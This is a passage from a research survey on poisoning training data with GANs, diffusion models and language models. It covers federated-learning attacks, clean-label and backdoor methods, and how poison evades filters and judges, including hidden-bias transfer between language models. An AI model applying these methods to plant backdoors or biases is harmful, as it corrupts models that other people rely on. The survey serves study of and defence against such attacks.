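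*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that watermark and provenance checks require more coordination between institutions than exists today.

Detectors look for traces that the generator left by accident, so they do not need the attacker's cooperation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which participants correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time. They write that automated detectors do little better, because ordinary processing after an image is created can defeat them. This is a serious weakness for web data because websites routinely resize and compress images.

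Detection is even harder when the generator is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues observe that newer diffusion models do not leave the artefacts that were common in GAN images. A detector trained to rely on those artefacts would therefore have little evidence that an image was synthetic. An attacker who trains a private generator creates the same problem for every detector, because no detector's developer has seen that generator's output. The attacker could also use a public detector as a second discriminator during training, so that the generator learns to avoid the traces the detector relies on.

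Detectors built for photographs may also be of no use on other data, such as emails, sensor readings or pGAN's handwritten digits.

Even a perfect detector of synthetic data would not separate poison from useful synthetic data. Ivezic notes that GANs are still used to make artificial medical records and tables of data where real examples are scarce. Suppose a dataset of one million images contains 100,000 harmless synthetic images and 1,000 poisoned ones from a GAN. A perfect detector would flag 101,000 images, of which about 1% would be poisoned. Deleting them all would remove the GAN's poison, but also the harmless synthetic images, which make up a tenth of the dataset. Any genuine photographs with flipped labels would remain.

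### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for synthetic content and for data poisoning. According to the European Commission, Article 50(2) requires companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before the August date. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting the Act's transparency duties.

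These marks should make ordinary synthetic images in web data easier to recognise, provided the marks survive copying and editing. They will do little to expose deliberate poison, because someone trying to sabotage a model is unlikely to mark their images.

Article 15 deals with poisoning directly, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. The article does not specify which measures to use, such as hashes or filters. Under the EU's 2026 regulation, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

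The National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published non-binding guidance on AI data security in May 2025. It advises organisations to track where their data comes from, verify files with hashes, and authenticate changes with digital signatures.

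## What if the attacker is one of many parties training a shared model?

Outlier filters, hashes and signatures all depend on someone inspecting the training data. Nobody can inspect all of it in federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train one model together while each keeps its own data private. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google uses federated learning for next-word suggestions in its Gboard keyboard, Apple uses it for Siri's speech recognition, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

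Training proceeds in rounds. A server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model, whose parameters are w. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back the change in the parameters, called an update. The server then averages the updates:

new w = w + (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(n)) / n,

where n is the number of clients in the round and Δ(i) is the update from client i.

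The server receives only updates, so it cannot compare an image with its neighbours or check where the image came from. Defences that examine training data therefore fail in this setting, as the survey *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) notes. The server can look for unusual updates instead, but honest updates also differ from one another. For example, in FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting divided by writer, clients have distinct styles and widely varying amounts of data (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, 2026).

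To avoid detection, the attacker only needs poisoned images that produce a normal-looking model update. The images don't have to look natural, because the attacker assigns their labels and no person ever sees them.

### Imitating data the attacker has never seen

A client that wants to make the shared model misread 7s may have no pictures of 7s. *Poisoning attack in federated learning using generative adversarial nets* (2019) describes how such a client could make its own. The client joins as an ordinary participant, trains a GAN to imitate typical examples of the other clients' data, mislabels the imitations, trains its copy of the model on them, and sends the resulting update to the server.

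The attacker has no real 7s to train a discriminator on, so they use the shared model as the discriminator. The shared model has learned from everyone's data, so the probability it gives to "7" reflects what other people's 7s look like. The attacker adjusts the generator until the shared model confidently classifies the generated images as 7s. The server sends out an improved model every round, so the attacker's discriminator gets better without extra work.

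The 2019 experiments reached more than 80% accuracy on both the attacker's task and the model's normal one. However, the attacker also multiplied its updates before sending them so that they would count for more in the average. Tampering with the update itself is called model poisoning, and it requires control of the client's software as well as its data. *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Scheme Based on Generative Adversarial Network* describes an attack that uses a GAN-made trigger and also multiplies the updates, because averaging would otherwise cancel the backdoor.

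*PoisonGAN* (2021) generalizes the idea. It recreates the victims' data from successive versions of the shared model, then uses it for label flipping or a backdoor. Whereas pGAN rewards its generator directly for causing harm, PoisonGAN uses its generator to supply examples that the attacker could not otherwise obtain, and the harm comes from a separate step, such as flipping the labels. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) similarly uses a conditional GAN to make digits that are missing from the attacker's own data, and labels them wrongly.

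An attacker can learn from the shared model what is typical of a class, but not what any particular picture looks like. In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) note that this kind of imitation requires some prior knowledge of the victim's data and works only if the members of a class resemble one another. Handwritten 7s do, but photographs of dogs vary much more. The attack in *Fabricated Flips*, by Huang, Zhao and colleagues, needs no real data, but it is meant only to lower overall accuracy.

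### Blurring the fakes on purpose

Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* that earlier attacks tend to be detectable because they cause statistical anomalies. In their alternative, VagueGAN, a malicious client trains a generator on its own data, then replaces that data with the generator's output, which is noisy but looks legitimate. A 2025 attack on image-generating systems is also called VagueGAN but is unrelated.

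In VagueGAN, Sun and colleagues changed the GAN's objective to weaken the contest between generator and discriminator, so that some noise stays in the images. The attacker can choose how much. Noisier images do more harm but are easier to notice. pGAN's detectability weight offers a similar choice, but pGAN generates examples that contradict the classifier, while VagueGAN degrades the data in every class.

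Sun and colleagues tested VagueGAN on five image collections, with 5% to 30% of clients malicious, and compared it with PoisonGAN. They found VagueGAN generally stealthier and more damaging to accuracy than earlier attacks.

They also found a weakness in the attack. A generator's output is more uniform than real data, so the models that malicious clients train on it are unusually consistent. They tested a defence that flags models too consistent to have come from real data, whereas most defences in federated learning flag updates that stand out from the rest. It identified GAN-poisoned models better than the defences they compared it with. An attacker who knew about the check could try mixing genuine examples with the generated ones, or training a different generator for each client. Honest clients with very repetitive data, such as a sensor that hardly ever records a change, might also be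 flagged.

Nowroozi and colleagues tried VagueGAN on records of network traffic, which a model had to classify as benign or malicious. One client in ten was the attacker. When 1% of that client's data was poisoned, the shared model's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 19.6% on one dataset and from 80.3% to 17.6% on the other. They concluded that a server would easily notice the attack.

Those figures are hard to trust. If the clients held equal amounts of data, the poison made up only about 0.1% of all the training data. The figures also contradict the paper's abstract, which states that VagueGAN did not significantly affect accuracy. The label-flipping results were erratic too. On the first dataset, flipping 1% of the malicious client's labels cut accuracy to 4%, but flipping 3% left it at 96.8%.

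The training losses suggest that the models were very unsure of most of their answers even without an attack. The clients' average losses were then 0.64 and 0.68, and a model that gives both answers a 50% probability has a loss of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A trivial change could therefore have reversed many predictions at once, whether or not it came from poison.

### Teaching the discriminator a wrong label

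*PoiCGAN* aims to cause one specific mistake, such as classifying rust as corrosion. Its discriminator judges an image and its label together. During training, the attacker presents real pictures of rust labelled "corrosion" as genuine pairs, along with correctly labelled pictures of the other classes, and treats generated images labelled "corrosion" as fake. Given the label "corrosion", the generator can therefore fool the discriminator by producing a picture of rust, which already carries the wrong label.

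The researchers tested this on three sets of industrial images: power line defects, steel defects, and surface textures. Of the 20 clients, 40% were malicious, and the server used ten clients in each round. From round 50 of 200, the malicious clients trained only on poison. They did not enlarge their updates in the main experiments, so these results come from data poisoning alone.

On average, PoiCGAN caused the model to make the intended mistake on 84% of the relevant test images and lowered its overall accuracy from 94% to 85%. PoiCGAN's margin over earlier attacks was 16 to 31 percentage points, not the 84% given in the abstract. The earlier attacks also reduced accuracy more, by over 20 points on average.

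The gap was wider when the server had a defence. Krum keeps the update closest to most of the others. RLR adjusts the learning rate when the updates' directions or sizes look abnormal. FLAME groups similar updates, limits the influence of suspicious ones and adds noise. The table shows how often each attack caused its intended mistake. The distance-aware attack targets the wrong class that the model most easily confuses with the right one.

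| Defence and images | Label flipping | Tampered updates | Distance-aware attack | PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, power lines | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% | 56.5% |
| RLR, steel | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Krum, textures | 15% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

This directly compares GAN-made poison with flipped labels under the same defences, which the pGAN experiments did not do, but the comparison is small. Each defence was tested on only one set of images, so the table cannot show which defence is best. The power-line percentages match 2, 3 and 13 images out of 23. With so few images, the true rate behind PoiCGAN's 56.5% could plausibly be from about 37% to 74%, although its lead over the others is too large to be caused by rounding.

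Training the generator for longer made its images look more like the real source class, but beyond a certain point the attack succeeded less often. The researchers explain that near-perfect images turn the method into plain label flipping, which conflicts more sharply with what the model learns from honest clients. Too little training also made the attack fail, because the images had few recognisable features of the source class. On the textures, an intermediate amount of training gave an 80% success rate and an overall accuracy close to 90%.

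The researchers also measured the distance between the malicious clients' models and the honest ones. On the power-line images, the centres of the two groups were about a fifth as far apart under PoiCGAN as under the closest rival attack. But they measured this after reducing each model's millions of parameters to two numbers, and even then the malicious and honest models formed two separate groups. They did not test the consistency check that Sun and colleagues had designed for models trained on a GAN's output.

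### What averaging does to a few attackers

In all these attacks, the malicious update is averaged with the other clients' updates. If m of the n clients in a round are malicious and their updates are of normal size, they contribute m/n of the change to the model. The honest clients contribute the rest, and their updates tend to counteract the attack.

Suppose the attacker controls one client in a thousand and the server picks 50 at random for each round. About 95% of rounds then include no malicious client. When one does take part, its update makes up a fiftieth of the average, and the next malicious update comes, on average, about twenty rounds later. Sun and colleagues saw accuracy recover after rounds in which few attackers took part, even when attackers made up a much larger share of clients.

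Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the effect with shares of attackers they considered realistic. The server used plain averaging with no defence. One of their datasets, Purchase, is a set of shopping records.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Tampered updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
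| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Poisoned data lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Tampering with updates did more damage with a tenth as many clients, because the attacker could make each update as large as necessary. A simple defence called norm-bounding removes much of that advantage. The server sets a maximum length τ and scales any longer update down to it. An attacker who enlarges an update fifty times to offset the averaging then has no more influence than an honest client whose update reaches the limit. With defences like this, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most of the settings tested.

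The data poisoning in these tests was label flipping, not GAN-made poison. Shejwalkar and colleagues strengthened it by varying the number of flipped examples, since more of them produce a larger update. They found that limiting how much data each client may contribute was an effective defence. The same limit should restrain a client that uses a generator to produce extra examples.

Their results apply only to attacks on overall accuracy, so they do not show that averaging stops an attack such as PoiCGAN, which tries to cause one specific mistake, or a backdoor, which honest data may hardly contradict. Averaging may also protect rare classes poorly. If only a few clients hold pictures of a certain defect, many rounds will include none of those clients, and those rounds will have no honest examples to counteract an attacker who mislabels imitations of the defect.

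### How many clients could an attacker control?

Most GAN experiments give the attacker a far larger share of clients than an attacker could control in a large public system. Shejwalkar and colleagues put Gboard at about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of its clients would take 250 million devices. The 40% used in PoiCGAN would take 400 million. Even the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues used in their data-poisoning tests would take a million. *BadSampler* (2024), which presents a new poisoning attack, also describes earlier work as making unrealistic assumptions about the number of clients, the share the attacker controls, and what the attacker knows.

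An attacker could more plausibly control a larger share of clients where clients are easy to fake. According to *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), an attacker who takes over real devices can expect to control less than 1% of clients, while one who creates fake clients may reach more than 10%. Fake clients cost little to create because free software can imitate many phones on a single computer. Gboard and Siri have protections against them, but a service built on less secure software may not.

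A fake client has no real data, but a generator could provide synthetic data for it. Mozaffari and colleagues propose an attacker who takes over a handful of real devices, trains a generator on their data, and uses its output to supply many fake clients. The attack goes beyond data poisoning, because the attacker uses the synthetic data to estimate what honest updates look like, then designs harmful updates that the server will accept.

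In a small group of organisations, one malicious member is a large share of the clients: 10% if ten hospitals train a model together. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such groups safer than this percentage suggests, because the members are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software. In their experiments, data poisoning had no effect on overall accuracy in groups of this kind, even with plain averaging. PoiCGAN, which tries to cause one specific error, had a higher success rate as the share of malicious clients rose. Its researchers chose 40%, equivalent to eight dishonest factories out of twenty, as the best balance between success and overall accuracy.

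## Do newer generators make better poison than GANs?

Diffusion models and language models probably make better poison than GANs, but no study appears to have compared them directly. The evidence comes from separate experiments with different goals. Attackers who start from diffusion-generated images have needed fewer poisoned images than attackers who start from ordinary photographs, and language models write fluent text without a discriminator.

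Image synthesis moved to diffusion models partly because they train more steadily than GANs and give better pictures, as *VAGUEGAN* notes.

### Steering a picture while it forms

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a real picture x₀ with random noise n,

x(t) = √a(t) · x₀ + √(1 − a(t)) · n,

where a(t) shrinks as the step number t rises, so later steps contain more noise. A network learns to estimate n from x(t). To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it uses the network's estimate to work out a rough version of the finished picture, then adds back slightly less noise than before.

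Because a rough picture exists at every step, a user can steer the process. They choose a loss that measures how far the rough picture is from what they want, and add its gradient to the noise estimate:

steered estimate = estimated noise + s · gradient of the loss.

The program then removes this steered noise, which moves the picture in the direction that lowers the loss. The number s sets the strength of the steering. The user can change the loss or s without retraining the diffusion model, whereas a pGAN attacker has to train a new generator to change the balance between harm and realism.

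### Better starting pictures for old attacks

Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, used steering to improve clean-label attacks. These attacks usually start with randomly chosen photographs and alter their pixels slightly. Some photographs work much better than others as starting points, so the researchers generated suitable ones.

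They steered with two losses. An ordinary classification loss keeps the picture recognisable as its assigned class, say a bird. The second loss, taken from the Gradient Matching attack, is low when a picture would affect training much as the mislabelled target would:

poisoning loss = 1 − cos(gradient from the picture, gradient from the target with its false label).

Souri and colleagues weighted the second loss very lightly, to preserve image quality and keep the image in its own class. This trade-off resembles the one set by pGAN's detectability weight, but the realism comes from a diffusion model that has already learned what real images look like.

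An established attack then alters the steered pictures' pixels within a fixed limit, and the attacker keeps the pictures with the lowest poisoning loss. For single targets, the researchers used Gradient Matching, which they call Witches' Brew. For backdoors, they used Sleeper Agent, whose trigger never appears in the training data. The table gives success rates against networks trained from scratch, with pixel changes of up to 6% of the full range.

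| Goal and dataset | Poisoned images (share) | Established attack alone | With guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, CIFAR-10 | 25 (0.05%) | 0% | 30% |
| One target, CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 20% | 70% |
| One target, ImageNet | 50 (0.004%) | 0% | 50% |
| One target, ImageNet | 100 (0.008%) | 20% | 80% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 29% | 48% |
| Backdoor, ImageNet | 100 (0.008%) | 3.5% | 14% |

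Each rate is an average over only ten randomly chosen pairs of classes or images, so the exact figures are uncertain. Some of the gain may also come from selection, because the researchers generated many more pictures than they used. The advantage was smaller when the attacker did not know the victim's type of network. When 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images made for one network were used against a larger one, guided diffusion succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 20% for Witches' Brew alone.

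To check the labels, Souri and colleagues asked people to sort 500 steered pictures and 500 genuine CIFAR-10 photographs into the ten classes. The annotators chose the assigned class for 96.8% of the steered pictures and 93% of the genuine ones. But they saw the steered pictures before the poison's pixel changes were added, and nobody asked them to pick out the fakes. They might have been able to, since the steered pictures tend to take on the target's colours.

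Souri and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their attacks bypass all seven defences they tested. The spectral signatures filter cut the backdoor's success rate from 48% to 16% and lowered the model's accuracy by two percentage points. The other six defences left the backdoor's success rate between 24% and 48%. The three defences tested against the single-target attack cut its success rate from 70% to between 40% and 50%. The researchers tuned the defences to keep accuracy high, and stricter settings can stop more poison.

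These experiments do not show how well a GAN would have done. One rival attack, Turner and colleagues' backdoor with correct labels, succeeded less than 1% of the time with 50 images, but Souri and colleagues do not specify whether they used its GAN version. A fair test would run the same attack with photographs, GAN images and diffusion images as starting pictures, then apply the same filter to each set.

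GANs still need less compute, because guided diffusion takes many steps per image and computes extra gradients at every step. Souri and colleagues also needed a diffusion model trained on all or most of the victim's dataset. They leave open whether a general-purpose image generator would work.

### Why faint triggers can disappear

Diffusion models tend to produce clean, natural pictures, which can work against an attacker. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the threat that Rawat, Levacher and Sinn had examined with GANs. The attacker publishes a tampered diffusion model that adds a hidden trigger to every picture of one class. A victim uses the model to enlarge a training set, and a classifier trained on that set learns the backdoor from correctly labelled pictures.

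This worked when the attacker trained a small diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10, with success rates from about 60% to nearly 100%. Training most large models from scratch is too expensive, so the researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on pictures with a faint trigger. The backdoor then succeeded only 2.5% of the time.

Lu and colleagues give three reasons. Stable Diffusion's earlier training makes it resist new fine-grained patterns. It also works on a compressed version of each picture, which loses fine detail, and the denoising steps tend to remove a faint trigger along with the noise. Lu and colleagues got much better results with a trigger designed to survive blurring and a modified training objective. Souri and colleagues' method avoids the problem because the attacker makes the final pixel changes after the diffusion model has finished.

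### Text that reads normally

Language models can already write plausible text, so an attacker does not need to train a discriminator. Such fluent text weakens filters based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. *MIRAGE* (2025) compared several kinds of poisoned documents. Those made by altering individual words or word fragments had unusually high perplexity, and a language model used as a detector flagged up to 100% of some crude kinds, but fluent poisoned documents passed both checks.

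In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a perplexity filter did worse than guessing against false passages written by a language model, because they read more smoothly than genuine text. Muñoz-González and colleagues had seen the same effect in images, where their filter rejected a smaller share of pGAN's poison than of the genuine data. Both text studies concern documents that a system looks up while answering questions, but a passage has the same perplexity when a developer uses it for training.

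Filters for training text have also done badly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on examples for fine-tuning a language model. Most configurations found none of the poison.

Plausible but faulty material is already on the web. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed wrong text and code to the programs that collect training data. Two-thirds of its code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of them passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. The pipeline checks the code's form but not whether it is correct. Zhang and colleagues also found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training. They did not measure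 how much the material harms a model.

### Poison with nothing visibly wrong

A careful reviewer could reject faulty code, but in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested poison whose individual examples look harmless. A language model with a hidden bias in favor of a subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to everyday requests. The answers did not openly refer to the subject, yet other language models trained on them developed the same bias.

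Earlier researchers had passed traits between models through unrelated data, but the effect almost vanished when the two models came from different families. Phantom Transfer worked across families. After training on answers written by Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan in about 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the chosen subject.

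Draganov and colleagues report that the poison survived 11 data-level defences, including a control that deleted a tenth of the examples at random. One defence was a language-model judge that was given the subject and an exact description of the attack. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poison, although similar judges had caught every poisoned example from several older attacks. Another defence used a different language model to paraphrase every answer. The strongest defence was a classifier trained on samples of the poison.

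The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini still named the subject after four of these treatments.

| Subject | Random deletion | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Classifier trained on poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Paraphrasing cut three of the four rates for this model by half or more, though Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so the rise for the United Kingdom may be chance. After paraphrasing, the model still named Reagan in a quarter of its answers, so the defence had not removed the poison.

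The trained classifier had to sort answers into five groups, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the answers do carry a trace of the hidden preference. The trace in each answer is weak, but training adds it up over as many as 52,000 answers, which may help explain why filtering is so hard.

The attack needs a lot of poison. In the main tests, the researchers poisoned every training example. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. By contrast, some backdoors in language models need only a roughly fixed number of examples. An attacker would probably achieve little by contributing a few answers to a large collection, but could achieve much more by publishing a whole dataset. The researchers did not test whether people reading the dataset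 would notice a pattern.

They advise auditing the trained model, including with methods that examine its internal workings, instead of relying on data filters alone. Asking the model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every test of the standard attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The audits did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger phrase.

### Poisoning the generator's own output

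Attackers can also poison the data that a generator learns from. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, changed which features occur together in the pictures a generator makes. One of their experiments linked being male with having high cheekbones in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. For two such features, the attack shifts the make-up of the training set by an amount δ:

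| Features in the picture | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Both | d | d + δ |
| Neither | a | a + δ |
| Only the first | c | c − δ |
| Only the second | b | b − δ |

Each feature stays as common as before, because c + d and b + d do not change. In the full attack on CelebA, men with high cheekbones rose from 13% to about 42% of the pictures, while men overall stayed at 42% and people with high cheekbones at 45%. The attacker only swaps genuine photographs for other genuine photographs, so a filter that scores them one at a time has nothing unusual to find.

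The generators reproduced part of the false link. The correlation between the two features rose from −0.14 to 0.44 in a GAN's output and from −0.06 to 0.16 in a diffusion model's. The diffusion model was less affected here, but this does not show which would make better poison, because the generators were the targets of the poisoning.

Mohus and colleagues judged stealth by whether each feature stayed equally common and whether overall image quality changed; they did not run a poison detector. They describe the quality scores as nearly identical, but in significance tests they found a difference for the GAN on CelebA, though none for the diffusion model. They argue that a victim would have no clean generator to compare with. The full attack replaced 58% of the training pictures. In a separate test on the GAN, the effect became statistically clear when the attacker controlled more than 10%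 of the data.

A defender who knows how often two features should occur together could detect the change by counting. The researchers propose checking every pair of labelled features for unusually strong links, which means 780 pairs for a dataset with 40 features. But many strong links are natural, and an attacker can choose a feature that nobody has labelled.

The 2025 VagueGAN is meant to produce a different change, a hidden signal that appears in the output when the input picture contains a small square. The evidence for it is weak. The square changed the output's brightness by 0.0236 on a scale from −1 to 1, about 1% of the range. A clean generator might show a similar change, since the square is already in the picture it receives, and *VAGUEGAN* doesn't report a clean generator's result for comparison.

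*VAGUEGAN* tested detection only with spectral signatures. The filter flagged the most unusual 10% of samples. Of those, 30% were poisoned, which amounted to 10.5% of all the poisoned samples. If 30% of the whole dataset was poisoned, as the training settings suggest, flagging 10% at random would work about as well. The filter evidently failed, but the main experiments started from a single image, so the result may not apply to ordinary datasets. *VAGUEGAN* also reports that the signal survived processing by Stable Diffusion, but does not measure how much remained.

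### Looking genuine without being typical

Newer attacks on classifiers still use poison designed to look genuine, but some deliberately place it far from typical data. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, trained a generator to add a different faint trigger to each picture, changing no pixel by more than 4/255, or about 1.6% of the range. Within that limit, the generator places the poisoned pictures where clean ones are rare.

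Their reasoning starts from a victim who trains the best possible classifier on the mixed data. Let λ be the poison share, p(x) how common a picture is among clean data, q(x) how common it is among pictures with the trigger, and m(x) the probability that a clean classifier gives to the attacker's chosen class. The poisoned classifier then gives that class the probability

[(1 − λ) p(x) m(x) + λ q(x)] / [(1 − λ) p(x) + λ q(x)].

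Suppose λ is 1% and m(x) is zero. If a picture is equally common in both groups, the poisoned classifier gives the chosen class a probability of 1%. If the picture is 99 times as common among pictures with the trigger, the probability is 50%, and at 990 times it is 91%. Separating the poison from clean data therefore strengthens the backdoor, and it also barely changes the classifier's answers on ordinary pictures.

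pGAN's discriminator makes the same comparison between poison and clean data, but pGAN uses it to pull poison towards genuine data, whereas DSA uses it to push poison away. What carries over from GANs is a learned generator that balances harm against a limit on appearance. The contest with a discriminator does not carry over, and neither does the assumption that stealthy poison should resemble typical data in every respect.

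With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, DSA's backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. It still succeeded 79% of the time after a defender trained the network further on clean pictures, compared with 9% for the best rival. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of clean examples near the poison, which means the extra training corrects little.

The poison was easier to deal with before training. SampDetox, a defence that looks for poisoned pictures by disturbing them slightly, cut DSA's success to 17%, though it cut rival attacks to 8% or less. The pictures also carry the attacker's chosen label regardless of what they show, so a person could spot a truck labelled as an aeroplane even if the trigger is invisible. The detection tests did not compare each picture's label with those of its neighbours.

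## How much poison does it take to lower overall accuracy?

At a poison ratio of 3%, simple label flips barely lower a neural network's accuracy, while carefully optimised poison has usually lowered it by 1 to 14 percentage points. Drops near 14 points require an attacker who knows the training data and the type of model and can use pixel values outside the normal range.

Apart from pGAN, little of this evidence comes from GANs. The stronger image attacks either use an autoencoder without a discriminator or adjust pixels directly, and the language model experiments used gibberish and French text.

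### Adding 3% to a full dataset

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, compared several attacks under the same conditions. They used all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas earlier studies had often used about 1,000 images or only two classes. They set aside 30% of the training images to measure damage during the attack, which left 42,000 for MNIST and 35,000 for CIFAR-10. A ratio of 3% meant adding 1,260 poisoned images to MNIST or 1,050 to CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the training data, the type of model and the training procedure, but not the test images.

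In their own attack, a network turns genuine labelled images into poisoned images with the same labels. The network is an autoencoder for CIFAR-10 and a small network that does the same job for MNIST. It has no discriminator, so it is not a GAN. The attacker first trains it to reproduce the training images, so that its output starts out looking genuine, and then adjusts it to raise the victim's loss on the images set aside.

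Each adjustment has to allow for how the victim's parameters will respond to the poison. The classical method calculates this by inverting a large matrix. Lu and colleagues approximated the result in a series of steps, each of which takes time proportional to the number of parameters. Their network also produces all the poison in one pass, so adding more poison does not lengthen the attack. On MNIST, the attack took 75 hours against a convolutional network, a standard design for images, compared with 2,153 hours for back-gradient optimisation.

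The table shows how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy by at a ratio of 3%. ResNet-18 is a widely used image network with 18 layers.

| Model | Accuracy without poison | Flipped labels | Back-gradient | pGAN | Autoencoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
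| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | – | – | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | – | – | 5.54 |

The drops look small partly because the networks made so few mistakes to begin with. The autoencoder attack roughly doubled both error rates, from 5% to 10.6% for ResNet-18 and from 0.9% to 2.0% for the MNIST convolutional network. But both models remained usable, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted the drop in accuracy to be much larger than the percentage of poison.

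pGAN did far more damage to the neural networks than flipped labels did, and somewhat less than the autoencoder attack. These pGAN figures come from researchers who were promoting a rival method, so they may not show pGAN at its best. pGAN's poison did hold up well against a filter that deleted the 3% of training examples with the highest loss, which reduced its damage by no more than 0.03 points. Zhao and Lao (2022), in *CLPA*, also used a GAN to lower overall accuracy, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report that their images look plausible to people and get past a filter based on singular value decomposition.

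Label flipping was a weak baseline because Lu and colleagues changed each label y to 10 − y (1 became 9, 2 became 8) without looking for the most harmful flips. Taken literally, the rule leaves 5s unchanged. They also tried as many flipped examples as clean ones, a ratio of 100%, and the two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy. Such small losses are surprising because, if those flips followed the same rule, the wrong label would have been about as common as the right one for most digits.

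Initial training on genuine images made the autoencoder attack stronger. Without it, the output looked different from MNIST digits, and the damage to the convolutional network fell from 1.11 to 0.41 points. With pGAN, however, giving realism more weight generally reduces the damage. The two findings are compatible because the initial training only gives the autoencoder a good starting point, whereas pGAN's discriminator penalises unrealistic images throughout training.

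An attacker who does not know the victim's model needs a good surrogate. Poison made against logistic regression lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison made against the convolutional network transferred better, lowering accuracy by 3.22 points for logistic regression and 1.47 for the fully connected network. Those drops were nearly as large as, or larger than, the drops from poison made specifically for those models.

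### Why small experiments overstate the damage

Attacks can become weaker as the training set grows, even if the poison ratio stays the same. Lu and colleagues showed this for back-gradient optimisation and Biggio and colleagues' 2012 attack, using 3% poison against classifiers that distinguish 1s from 7s. Back-gradient optimisation had worked well in 2017 on 1,000 training images, but on the full MNIST set it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. pGAN also did less damage on a larger training set. The poison ratio that works in a small experiment is therefore a poor guide to the ratio needed for a large dataset.

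Accuracy loss grows much more slowly than the amount of poison. When Lu and colleagues raised the poison ratio from 3% to 10%, ResNet-18's accuracy loss rose only from 5.54 to 6.28 points. At 100%, it was 17.21 points.

Attackers who alter existing images, as in DeepConfuse, can do much more harm, but they usually need access to all the training data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) observes that existing attacks of this kind assume the attacker can alter 100% of it.

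### When can poison produce a chosen model?

The small drops might mean that the attacks were poorly optimised, or that a little poison cannot do much harm. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) investigated this by comparing poisoning with direct tampering. Editing the parameters of the MNIST convolutional network by half their overall size lowered its accuracy by 24.78 points. The autoencoder's poison had changed the parameters more, by 74% of their size, but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. It moved them far enough to do more damage, but in a much less harmful direction.

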